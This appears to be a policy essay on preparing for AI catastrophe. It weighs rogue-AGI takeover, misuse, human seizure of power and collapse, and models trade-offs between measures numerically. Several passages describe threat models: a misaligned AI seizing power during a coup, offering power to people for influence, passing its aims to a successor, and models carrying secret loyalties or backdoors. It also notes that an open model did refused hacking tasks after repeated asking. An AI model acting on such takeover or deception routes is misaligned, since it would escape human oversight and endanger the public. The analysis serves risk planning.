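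Gruetzemacher also proposes defences based on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Autonomous weapons could require a cryptographic key held in separate hardware, and power stations could have a shutdown switch that only a person can operate. A superintelligence would then have to rely on riskier methods, such as persuading the person who controls the key or switch. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses similar hopes at RAND that critical infrastructure can be protected from a future superintelligence. These defences seem more promising than trying to outthink the AGI, but only if engineers install them widely and a single deceived employee can't override them.

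Organisations that use AI can limit the damage without waiting for governments to act. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires, and checking what else would fail if that system failed. A water company might let an AI system recommend pressure changes but not open the valves. The main difficulty is commercial pressure, because a system that can act by itself saves more labour.

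Governments have begun to plan for AI emergencies. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to threats including loss of control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) also want stronger protection for model weights, which would make a dangerous system harder to steal. Listing AI incidents in a national plan is a small step unless somebody has also decided who may disconnect a data centre and has practised doing it.

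### Whether defence against the strongest attacker covers the rest

If preparing for a rogue AGI also protected society from all other attackers, planners could focus on the most capable one. Peterson and colleagues claim that a world safe against AGI would already be safe against cyberattacks. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* extends the idea to terrorists, rogue states and AI companies that try to take over.

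A defence that stops every attack an AGI could make will also stop a criminal, as long as the criminal has no attacks that the AGI lacks. Software flaws fit this condition well. Once engineers have removed a flaw from a payment system, neither an AGI nor a criminal can exploit it.

But a lawful ruler doesn't need to break in. Suppose engineers have proved a country's payment system free of flaws, and the finance minister orders it to freeze the accounts of every opposition politician. The system checks that the order comes from the minister and carries it out correctly. The minister's options depend on legal authority that an outside attacker doesn't have, so they aren't part of A. Better security could even help the minister, since opponents couldn't bypass the order.

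Engineers can design for this case, but they have to treat the owner as a possible attacker, for example by requiring a court to approve any order that freezes thousands of accounts. Peterson and colleagues prefer decentralised designs partly because they worry about who would control a central one. Their claim is stronger if "safe" includes safety from the people in charge, but good code alone won't protect against those people.

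The claim also fails for threats that involve no attacker. A society could defeat every intruder and still lose its power grid to a solar storm, or let AI replace so many workers that most people lose their influence.

A defence that stops an AGI may also take 20 years to build or prove impossible, while ordinary criminals are attacking hospitals now. Peterson and colleagues treat secure software for the US electricity grid as by far their most urgent recommendation. They cite an estimate from the insurance market Lloyd's that a cyberattack on the grid could cost up to $1 trillion. A planner should therefore favour steps that stop weaker attackers while building towards the strongest defence.

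### The adaptation buffer

Defenders often get some warning, because dangerous abilities usually appear first in a few expensive models that their developers control. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before an ability spreads widely an "adaptation buffer". Attacking a power grid requires only a model good enough for that task, and the cost of building one falls quickly even while the most advanced models get more expensive. Toner therefore doubts that rules can keep such models from spreading for long, and would rather use the buffer to strengthen society's defences.

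Researchers estimate part of the buffer by measuring how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months since January 2026, based on an index that combines many tests of ability. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that a developer can't recall weights once it has released them.

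*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures hacking ability separately and puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show how either model would do against a well-protected company.

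Open models are also cheap to misuse. One long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open model. That model occasionally refused one of the short tasks, but it complied after the testers asked again a few times.

The true lag may be longer for the most dangerous work. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch AI's four months into nearly eight. A joint British and American evaluation found that a newer open model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI also cautions that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large advances it saw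 in two closed models in April 2026. But the theft of a closed model's weights could cut the lag short.

### What people can build in time

Four to seven months is long enough to use the best closed models to search widely used software for flaws and release fixes. In that time, a government could also write and rehearse a plan for a regional blackout, or distribute masks it has already stockpiled. But that is too little time to develop a universal flu vaccine, and probably too little for most hospitals to replace insecure equipment.

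Toner points out that the buffer can start before the ability exists, if people can see it coming. The time available is then

T = F + L,

where F is the time from a clear forecast to the ability's first appearance and L is the lag before it spreads. Large grid transformers take 12 to 24 months to replace. To have spares by the time an open model could help attack the grid, a power company would have to order them between 5 and 20 months before a closed model first had that ability. The lower figure assumes the quickest delivery and a seven-month lag, and the higher one assumes the slowest delivery and a four-month lag.

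Some AI abilities can be forecast. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models could do apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and began to complete expert-level tasks in 2025. Defenders watching that trend could have started preparing before anyone with an account had access to expert-level skills.

Such forecasts are uncertain, as the case of biology shows. When she wrote her essay, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had described its models as on the cusp of giving meaningful help. Yet in the laboratory trial that used models from mid-2025, novices with AI did no better than those without it. Her forecast may have been early, but that would give defenders more time. AISI measured the lag of four to seven months only for hacking, so defenders can't assume it is the same in biology.

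Some preparations have to become permanent because new abilities may arrive more often than every four months. A hospital group that needs nine months to approve, test and install a security update will be exposed for two to five months each time. It would gain more from cutting that to three months than from one expensive overhaul. Toner warns that even good use of the buffer may fail if several threats arrive together or if AI progress is very fast.

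She doesn't apply the idea to AI takeover, and the formula helps explain why. A rogue AGI could emerge inside the company that first builds it, before the capability spreads to others, so L would be zero. L would also be zero if a company executive used the newest model to seize power. Defenders against either threat would have only the time between a credible forecast and the first capable system to prepare, so shutdown plans and rules for joint military command need to be in place before that system exists.

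## Judging measures that reduce one threat and raise another

When a developer delays releasing its strongest model, everyone else gains time to build defences. But the delay also gives a few executives, and perhaps the officials they work with, abilities that nobody else can match. This is a cross-effect, in which a measure aimed at one threat changes the risk from another. Planners need to give cross-effects serious weight when the threats may be about equally likely.

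### Control against distribution

Barak draws an axis between control and distribution. Keeping a model private, keeping AI research secret and limiting open models all fall towards the control end. Wide access to AI and more openness from governments and AI companies about how they use it fall at the distribution end. More control lowers the risk of misuse and of rogue AI but raises the risk of a seizure of power, and more distribution has the opposite effects.

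Barak thinks neither extreme is likely to end well. He accepts restrictions that target specific, measurable risks and distrusts broad ones based on hypothetical risks. His rule works for misuse, where testers can measure how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory. It works less well for rogue AGI, because the first clear measurement might come from a system that nobody can stop.

The axis also combines how many people have access to a model with how many can inspect or challenge that access, though the two can vary separately. A law could let only 20 laboratories use a model that designs viruses, while auditors working for the legislature read the record of every use and a court rules on changes to the list of approved laboratories. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that much depends on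 accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. It adds that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power should explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail.

The table gives the likely direction of the cross-effects for three measures.

| Measure | Rogue AGI | Misuse | Seizure of power | Societal collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Lower risk: fewer developers and copies to watch | Lower, until others build or steal an equal model | Higher: a few people have abilities that others lack | Mixed: fewer attacks, but hospitals and utilities wait longer for help |
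| Wide surveillance | Lower, if it finds hidden training runs or escaped copies | Lower, if it finds plots early | Higher: it identifies opponents | Mixed: fewer attacks, but less public trust |
| Open release | Higher: nobody can recall a faulty or altered model | Higher: attackers can remove the safeguards | Lower, though computing power stays unequal | Mixed: more attacks, but less dependence on one supplier |

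### Restricted access

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes a prominent case for restricting advanced AI somewhat like the ingredients of a nuclear bomb. It argues for nonproliferation, which means keeping AI that could help make weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other rogue actors. It calls for governments to track advanced chips and for developers to protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into their systems. Chips are the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make.

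The comparison between chips and uranium weakens over time, because a bomb needs roughly as much uranium as it did decades ago, while the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. The price of GPT-3's performance fell to a tenth in two years. If the number of chips needed fell at that rate, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about ten in six years, and inspectors would have to look inside ordinary offices. Governments could still track chips to see who could train the most advanced systems, which is useful against a rogue AGI and might also reveal a secret project by someone planning a coup. To guard against a coup, legislators and courts need to see the register too, because a president with sole access could use it to identify rivals.

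Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung state the main objection to restriction, which is that people who controlled an AGI would hold unprecedented power, and plausibly nobody can be trusted with that much. The size of the trusted group therefore matters a great deal. A rule that leaves five competing companies with the strongest models and a rule that merges those companies into a single government project both restrict access, but the first is much less dangerous in this respect.

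A small group is also a tempting target, so security has to improve as access narrows. Someone who took over the only model could gain everything the restriction was meant to protect, whereas stealing one of many similar models would give the thief little power over the other owners. One reader of Forethought's report on coups pointed out that a hacker might impersonate a trusted insider or secretly alter the training code.

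The best degree of restriction also differs between fields. Barak wants at least as much effort to go into helping software defenders as into blocking attackers, because defenders can use the same models to repair their systems. Denying a hospital such a model does harm even if no one is planning a coup. In biology, he sees a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions as a way to gain time for other defences. A government could follow both recommendations by withholding help with pathogens from the public while giving hospitals and small utilities early access to tools that find software flaws.

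### Wide surveillance

Bostrom's estimate of the cost of monitoring everyone on Earth doesn't account for mistakes in identifying threats. Suppose a system monitors 50 million adults, 50 of whom are planning mass murder. If it flags 99 per cent of the plotters and one in 1,000 innocent people, it would report about 50 plotters and 50,000 innocent people, so only about one report in 1,000 would be correct.

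There are too few human investigators to follow up all those reports, and this shortage protects people from their own government, but AI could remove it. Barak has warned of a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", meaning AI tax inspectors that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign when told to pursue a government's opponents. With enough of them, officials could open a file on each of the 50,000 and look for any offence.

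The evidence for the harm is also stronger than the evidence for the benefit. *AI-tocracy* links facial recognition in China to less unrest. The claim that mass monitoring would stop AI-assisted catastrophes is still a prediction, and a careful plotter might escape notice.

An AI monitor could reduce the intrusion by deleting everything it doesn't report. But whoever controls the monitor decides what it reports, and could have it start reporting opposition meetings within an afternoon, without installing any new cameras. It is safer to monitor dangerous materials and machines than people. Screening DNA orders, for example, reveals a lot about who wants parts of a virus but almost nothing about their political views. This approach would miss attacks that need no unusual supplies, which is a real drawback, but a government could accept it for most threats and still keep a working opposition.

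### Open release

Openly releasing a model's weights gives up much of the protection against misuse while removing only part of the advantage of the powerful. A terrorist who wants expert advice needs only one copy of the model, but a court or newspaper that wants to match a powerful company also needs computing power. If the company can run a million copies and a university can run 100, the university is still outnumbered 10,000 to one after the company publishes the weights.

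Publishing a model's weights has other benefits for people who fear a coup. Outside researchers can search the weights for a secret loyalty, and a court can run a copy that the company can't alter or switch off. Delaying publication by some months would keep most of these benefits and give defenders time to fix the flaws that the model can find. The delay becomes dangerous if the company's private models improve so quickly that the published ones are too weak to counter them.

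Publishing weights is also irreversible, whereas a company can widen a restricted programme month by month and stop when something goes wrong. When the risks are unclear, this favours starting with narrow access and widening it. But those who benefit from narrow access may never agree to widen it, so someone outside that group needs to enforce the schedule.

### The argument from destructive weapons

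Some writers think AI will make a large concentration of power unavoidable. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an informal forum post, sets out the argument and invites objections. Its author assumes that ASI will make it possible to design cheap weapons that have no practical defence. The author then argues that, as training costs fall, more and more people will be able to build such an ASI, and some of them will use the weapons or build an ASI that goes rogue and uses them.

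Deterrence by threat of retaliation won't help for long, the author argues, because it breaks down as the number of armed parties grows. An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. If each party has a 0.1 per cent chance of using its weapon in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of nine parties does so is

1 − 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.9 per cent.

With 1,000 parties it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

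The post concludes that a central authority must take dangerous AI away from others before it becomes cheap, and must be strong enough to overcome resistance. Its author expects the American and Chinese governments to take over the first ASI laboratories and fill this role together. Ordinary people could still use AI that the authority had checked. For example, a superhuman AI medical researcher might design drugs for anyone but be unable to help with a bioweapon.

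The post suggests that the authority could keep public AI safe by monitoring it, aligning it in advance or building in a backdoor. But a backdoor that blocks work on bioweapons could also block work for an opposition party, and a plotter would want to install one. Outside auditors would therefore need to check the authority's safeguards.

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* goes further and suggests that concentrated power may be the least bad practical aim, because people who control an obedient ASI and have no rivals would be so safe that they would probably behave better over time. It considers broad access unlikely to stay stable, arguing that past balances of power lasted because rulers depended on the governed and had limited information and force. But an obedient ASI would free its owners from these limits, so the argument is at least as good a reason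 to fear a monopoly as to fear broad access.

### Alternatives to a monopoly

A reader of *New 80k problem profile* put the case from destructive weapons to Hadshar and tried to rule out the alternatives. The reader argued that defences would have to work against every cheap weapon an ASI could design, that agreements would fail with too many parties, and that controls on materials would fail if the weapons could be made mostly from common ones. In the reader's view, even good defences would take time to install everywhere, so a government would hold a monopoly on ASI in the meantime.

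Hadshar agreed that some concentration is probably necessary, and possibly a lot, though she was unsure. She suggested that society might instead spread strategic power and build resilience, perhaps with "defensive enclaves". She thought this could work if capabilities were fairly evenly distributed, but not if the leaders were far ahead of everyone else. She also asked what the reader's proposal of wider political control over a small number of AIs would look like.

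The reader answered that a legislature could vote on an ASI's priorities, or that the system could consult digital representatives of all the voters. The reader thought most of the risk of a coup came from the project's early leaders, so legislators would also need to know more about the project and have more control over it. These arrangements would spread power without giving everyone a dangerous tool, but they work only if the votes bind the people who run the computers. If a president's staff can start any job they like, the legislature is only an adviser. Hardware that requires approval from two branches of government before running a large job would give the votes some force. A national legislature would still exclude people in other countries. This worried a reader of the coup report so much that control by the United Nations was the only arrangement they might accept.

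A critic of *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* rejected its whole approach, arguing that ordinary people gained political influence when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and that they will keep it only while they can threaten the powerful. The critic therefore considered cheap weapons desirable. The critic also doubted that a handful of terrorists could ever defeat an army, though they could hurt it.

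People who can't work, vote or fight have little to bargain with, so the point about rulers is sound, but it doesn't justify spreading pathogens. A gun can be aimed at an oppressor, but an engineered virus would kill the oppressed too. A threat gives people leverage only if they would rather not carry it out, and someone who wants everyone dead has no reason to bargain.

The argument from destructive weapons shows that if at least one cheap weapon has no adequate defence, and lack of access to AI is the main obstacle keeping attackers from it, somebody must restrict the relevant AI. It doesn't follow that one government must control all advanced AI, although a very general system would be hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts.

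### Defences that don't need a central authority

In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a way to avoid choosing between monopoly and disorder. He called it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words, including "defensive" and "decentralised". He argued that people should speed up technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, especially those that don't require handing power to a central authority.

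School air filters and encryption that anyone can use pass both of d/acc's tests, defence and decentralisation. Mass surveillance may help with defence but is not decentralised. A national missile shield is not decentralised either, because a single command must control it. In effect, the two tests select defences that reduce misuse without making it easier to seize power, so they are a good first check for a planner worried that reducing one threat will raise another.

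The hardest case is a threat that costs far more to defend against than to carry out. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* gives several examples. An attacker could start two pandemics and overwhelm a country that had prepared for one. A state could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on intercepting missiles, and a bomb in a shipping container could still destroy Washington. The post claims that spending on defence must grow exponentially as threats and attackers multiply, while an attacker's costs grow only linearly.

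It doesn't derive this claim, and a simple model gives a milder result. Say there are 20 kinds of weapon, and defence against each costs $50 billion a year. The total is

20 × $50 billion = $1 trillion,

or about 1 per cent of world GDP. The cost grows in proportion to the number of weapons. It is also likely to be lower than the total suggests, because clean indoor air works against many airborne pathogens. An attacker who spends $10 million on a weapon still pays only a hundred-thousandth as much as the defenders, but the defenders are vastly richer and can afford it. A high cost ratio defeats d/acc only if the whole bill is too large or if some defence isn't available at any price.

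Mirror life may be such a case. These hypothetical organisms would be made of mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and according to the post, plans based on outbreak monitoring and antibiotics would fail against them. Filters and protective suits might save some people. But if the organisms spread through the soil and killed crops, nothing a household or town could buy would protect the food supply. The only good defence would be to stop anyone from making the organisms, which requires common rules and someone to enforce them.

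So d/acc works better as a starting point than as a complete policy. Planners can use decentralised defences wherever they are good enough and accept central control of particular weapons where they aren't. Hadshar's correspondent, who wanted a central authority, argued that if people had a defence against one weapon but not another, society could allow the spread of AI that could design only the first. Each new defence therefore reduces how much AI a government has grounds to restrict.

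### Whether a human takeover could forestall a worse one

Davidson wrote that coups would deserve attention even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. In a forum discussion of the coup report, one reader objected that if a human takeover ended the race between developers, it might prevent the worse AI takeover and be the best thing that could happen to humanity. According to a follow-up comment, anyone who put the chance of AI takeover above 10 per cent should consider a higher chance of human takeover good.

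The claim can be worked out exactly. Let a human takeover lose a share h of the future's value, and let an AI takeover lose all of it. Call the probability of an AI takeover q if no human takeover happens, and r after one. Without a human takeover, the expected loss is q. With one, there is a probability r of losing everything and a probability 1 − r of losing only h, so the expected loss is

r + (1 − r)h = h + r(1 − h).

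A human takeover is the lesser loss only if

q > h + r(1 − h).

The 10 per cent threshold applies when h is 0.1 and r is zero. If some risk of AI takeover remains, q has to be higher. For example, if h is 0.1 and r is half of q, the condition becomes q > 0.1 + 0.45q, which gives a threshold of 0.1 / 0.55, or about 18 per cent.

| Risk of AI takeover that remains after a human takeover | Threshold for q if h = 0.1 | Threshold for q if h = 0.5 |
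|---|---|---|
| None (r = 0) | 10% | 50% |
| Half (r = q/2) | About 18% | About 67% |
| Four-fifths (r = 4q/5) | About 36% | About 83% |
| All of it (r = q) | Never met | Never met |

These thresholds are high compared with many researchers' estimates. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similar loss of human power has been 10 per cent or less, and that includes outcomes other than AI takeover. Estimates of 50 per cent or more would pass several of the thresholds. Davidson leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. If he is right, h is above 1 and no value of q is high enough.

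h also has to be an average over every ruler who might win. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* puts the risk of very bad outcomes under concentrated power at 1 to 10 per cent. Taking the higher figure, suppose that one ruler in ten would lose everything and the rest would lose 5 per cent. Then h is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, and the threshold when half the risk remains rises from 18 to about 25 per cent. The plotter's own calculation is suspect because a plotter who expects to be one of the good rulers will use a smaller h.

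The formula is also biased towards ordinary politics, because it assigns no loss to a future without any takeover. If misuse or collapse would destroy part of that future and a dictator would prevent it, the case for the dictator is stronger.

### Replies to the forestalling argument

Finnveden, a research analyst at Redwood Research who co-wrote the coup report, accepted that the remaining risk of AI takeover might be much lower after a successful coup, partly because the AI would have had a chance to keep power and handed it back, which suggests that its alignment was going well. But in that case an AI takeover was unlikely anyway, so the coup mostly replaced a future in which nobody took over. He also thought a coup attempt would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters couldn't easily use people to watch it when most people opposed the plot.

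An invented example shows how much this matters. Half the time alignment goes well, and the chance of an AI takeover is 5 per cent. The other half it goes badly, and the chance is 55 per cent. The average is 30 per cent, far above the simple threshold. Now someone attempts a coup. If alignment went well, the plotter wins, loses 10 per cent of the future's value and faces no further risk from AI. If it went badly, the attempt raises the chance of AI takeover to 80 per cent, and otherwise the plotter wins on the same terms. The expected loss is

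0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.46,

or 46 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if nobody had tried. The example uses figures chosen to make the point, but it shows that an average value of q can give the wrong answer.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that the remaining risk would fall much. A misaligned AI that found a human ruler useful for taking one country might keep using that ruler while it gathered more power. The international race could continue, and a world that had let someone seize the United States had probably neglected basic safety work as well. Finnveden replied that a country far enough ahead for an AI-enabled coup could probably end the international race too, but he conceded that this argument fails if the race is close. Depending on the definition, a ruler whom the AI will later discard could count as a human or an AI takeover, but he noted that the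 practical result is the same.

The forestalling argument depends on a coup greatly reducing the risk of AI takeover, and both sides of this exchange weaken it. If Finnveden is right, the risk was already low in the cases where a person wins, and if the other participant is right, the risk stays high after the coup.

The same participant argued that trying to prevent coups usually makes AI takeover less likely too. A leader who can win personal control of the world has more reason to race, so removing that possibility slows the race. A misaligned AI could also offer power to greedy people in return for influence, and checks on those people would make the offer harder to accept. Audits that look for secret loyalties can also find other hidden goals, and security that stops an insider from tampering with training can stop a misaligned AI from passing its aims to its successor. Clear rules for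 military AI make both coups and AI takeover harder.

There are exceptions. The participant guessed that a single, centralised AI project would make a human takeover more likely and an AI takeover less likely, so blocking such a project would have the opposite effects. If blocking it lowered the chance of human takeover by 4 percentage points and raised that of AI takeover by 1, then, for changes this small, it would do more good than harm if 4h is greater than 1, that is, if h is above a quarter. Transparency is a less certain case, because someone who trusted one company to solve alignment might fear that disclosure would hinder it. Finnveden's advice to check each measure separately is better than a general rule for or against preventing coups.

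### Signs that a measure is backfiring

When a measure reduces one threat but raises another, planners can correct it more easily if they decide in advance what to look for. A restriction on a dangerous ability loses much of its purpose once models that anyone can download have that ability, because attackers can use those models while law-abiding hospitals and courts still wait for access. The agency in charge could test open models every few months and be required to justify any restriction on abilities those models already have.

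It is a bad sign if security agencies are added to a restriction's list of trusted users while courts, legislators and outside auditors are left off, or if an emergency limit is renewed without a new assessment. Another warning sign is a rival state starting a secret programme in response, since the restriction may then have made war or a careless AI project more likely.

Overseers of a surveillance system can count how many of its cases concern the threat that justified it. If most of the cases from a system built to find bioweapons concern tax offences or protests, its purpose has changed. Overseers can't check this without the system's logs, so losing access to them is itself a reason to suspend the system.

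If, after an open release, criminals are quicker to exploit the flaws the model finds than the owners of old equipment are to fix them, the next release should wait. If only large companies have enough computing power to make good use of the model, the release has done little to spread power, and public money for computing in courts and universities may do more.

Measures against coups need the same scrutiny. One reader of the coup report imagined leaders who responded to the danger by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies and acting against people they disliked. A planner can check who appoints the overseers, whether the opposition has a say, and whether the overseers have ever ruled against the person who appointed them.

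## Setting priorities with numbers

A measure that lowers one risk and raises another can still be worth its price, and so can a measure that helps only a little against every threat. To compare such measures, a planner can estimate three numbers for each threat: its probability over a fixed period, its severity, and the share of the risk that the measure would remove. Multiplying the three and adding up the results for all the threats gives the measure's benefit:

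benefit = Σ (probability × severity × share removed).

Severity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the loss of everything valuable in humanity's future. The share of a threat that a measure removes is negative if the measure makes the threat worse. Measures can be compared this way only if they cost the same, so a planner has to ask what the next $1 billion would do for biodefence rather than how good biodefence is in general.

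### A worked example

Every input in this table is invented, although the probabilities are close together, as they are in the expert surveys.

| | Rogue AGI | Misuse | Seizure of power | Societal collapse | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 3% | 4% | 3% | |
| Severity | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | |
| Share removed by biological and cyber hardening | 3% | 20% | 2% | 10% | 0.0046 |
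| Share removed by audits and shared access | 6% | 2% | 15% | 1% | 0.0063 |
| Share removed by backup food and power | 0.5% | 3% | 0% | 25% | 0.0028 |
| Share removed by one licensed AI project | 15% | 25% | −30% | 5% | 0.0042 |

Under the licensed project, a government would let one organisation build the most advanced AI and forbid everyone else to try. This policy limits development rather than preparing defences, but a government would have to choose between it and the other policies. Assuming that it costs the same as the others understates its cost, because the ban would also stop a lot of useful work.

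For hardening, the sum is

0.05 × 1 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.0046.

Hardening removes only 3 per cent of the risk from a rogue AGI, but that reduction accounts for a third of hardening's benefit. Risk, measured as probability times severity, is 0.05 for rogue AGI and 0.009 for misuse, so a small percentage cut in rogue AGI risk is worth as much as a much larger percentage cut in misuse risk.

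The licensed project gains 0.0075 by making a rogue AGI less likely and loses 0.0060 by making a seizure of power more likely, for a net gain of 0.0015. Reducing misuse and collapse adds another 0.0027, which brings the total to 0.0042. Because the two large figures are guesses that mostly cancel out, a modest error in either can change the total a great deal.

### Setting rogue AGI to zero

A planner can test how much this ranking depends on rogue AGI by setting its probability to zero and leaving everything else unchanged. As a second test, the planner can lower the severity of a seizure of power from 0.5 to 0.1.

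| Measure | Original benefit | Rogue AGI at zero | Severity of seizure at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and cyber hardening | 0.0046 | 0.0031 | 0.0043 |
| Audits and shared access | 0.0063 | 0.0033 | 0.0039 |
| Backup food and power | 0.0028 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 |
| One licensed AI project | 0.0042 | −0.0033 | 0.0090 |

Without rogue AGI, backup food and power keep about nine-tenths of their benefit, hardening keeps two-thirds and audits keep half. All three are still worth having, and their ranking stays the same. Only the licensed project changes from helpful to harmful.

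The project's benefit is 0.15p − 0.0033, where p is the probability of a rogue AGI. It does net good only if p is above 0.0033 / 0.15, or 2.2 per cent. The benefit of audits is 0.06p + 0.0033, so the project ranks first only if

0.15p − 0.0033 > 0.06p + 0.0033,

which requires p to be above about 7.3 per cent.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's joint exercise, the sceptics put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12 per cent and the worried specialists put it at 20 per cent, so the two groups would fall on opposite sides of both thresholds. With these inputs, they could agree to pay for generators, vaccines and auditors without settling their argument, but they could not agree on the licensed project. That is a practical reason to start with the first three, and to put more effort into estimating the risk of rogue AGI before a government decides on the licensed project.

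The test's result follows from the shares in the table, so the test doesn't prove that any real measure is independent of rogue AGI. A food store useful only during a war against machines would lose nearly all its benefit.

### Changing how bad a dictatorship would be

Someone might give a seizure of power a severity of 0.1 because most coups affect only one country, or because they expect a ruler to preserve most of what makes the future valuable. The licensed project then scores 0.0090, more than twice as much as any other measure, and audits drop from first place to third.

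A smaller change would be enough. The project ranks above audits if the severity is below about 0.39, and does net harm if it is above 0.85. Davidson leans towards rating a human takeover as worse than an AI takeover, so he would use a severity of 1 or more and reject the project. No experiment can settle the right severity, because it is partly a judgement about what life under a permanent ruler would be worth.

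Other inputs are easier to check. The evidence that audits can prevent a seizure of power is weak. If audits and shared access removed less than about 6.7 per cent of that risk, rather than the assumed 15 per cent, hardening would rank first. A funder could plant secret loyalties in several test models and ask auditors to find them, to learn whether 15 per cent is roughly right. The trial would cost little compared with the programme, and its result could change which programme the funder chooses. A better estimate of how much backup food helps against misuse would not affect that choice, since no plausible value would move that measure from last place.

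### When threats or measures overlap

The formula adds up the threats as if they were separate. If 2 of the 3 percentage points for collapse are cases in which a rogue AGI brings down the power grid, and the 5 points for rogue AGI include the same cases, the table counts them twice.

Taking the shared cases out of the collapse column leaves 1 point there. If backup food and power do as little in the shared cases as in other cases of rogue AGI, their benefit falls from 0.0028 to 0.0013. But the backups may matter more when the AGI attacks by causing a blackout, because people who still have food and radios can fight back. If the backups remove 10 per cent of the risk in the shared cases, their benefit rises to 0.0032. Counting an overlap twice can therefore make a measure look better or worse than it is. The planner should give the shared cases a separate column and estimate each measure's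 effect there.

Measures also overlap. If one measure removes 10 per cent of the risk of collapse and another removes 25 per cent of what is left, together they remove 32.5 per cent, not 35. They can make each other more useful too. A licensed project raises the risk of a seizure of power by 30 per cent, so audits that remove 15 per cent of that risk achieve a larger absolute reduction when the project goes ahead. Hardening alone scores higher than the licensed project alone, but if effects multiply in this way, the licensed project and audits together score 0.0109, while hardening and audits together score 0.0107.

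That result depends on auditors working as well inside a government's only AI project as they do among competing companies, and they may well not. But it shows why a planner should score combinations of measures, particularly when one measure has a dangerous side effect that another could reduce.

### How neglect enters the sum

The first money spent in a field usually achieves more than the last. As a rough rule, suppose that each doubling of a field's budget removes the same share of a risk. An extra $10 million doubles a field that has $10 million. In a field that has $1 billion, it buys only

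log₂(1.01) ≈ 0.014

of a doubling, so it goes about 70 times as far in the smaller field. The rule is unreliable for very new fields, where there may be nobody to hire and no project ready to fund.

If the planner has estimated what share of a threat's risk the next dollar would remove, that estimate already accounts for how neglected the threat is. Giving a neglected threat extra points would count the same advantage twice. To estimate the share properly, the planner needs to know what companies, governments and other funders are already doing about the threat.

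### What rules and frameworks already cover

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a model needs before release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also covered harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control. Neither framework set a threshold for how much a model could help someone seize power.

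Anthropic comes closer in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave. The constitution forbids them to help any person or group gain extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks. But this rule is part of the model's character, so it fails against anyone who can train a version without it.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other serious risks, which could include seizure of power, but the code doesn't specifically require them to examine it. Harmful manipulation overlaps with seizure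 of power, since a plotter might use AI to mislead voters or generals.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an AI system that commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a system that evades control. New York's RAISE Act, also from 2025, targets similar dangers. California's definition would not cover a governor who used obedient AI to cancel an election without bloodshed.

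On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Each company agrees to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee oversees the result.

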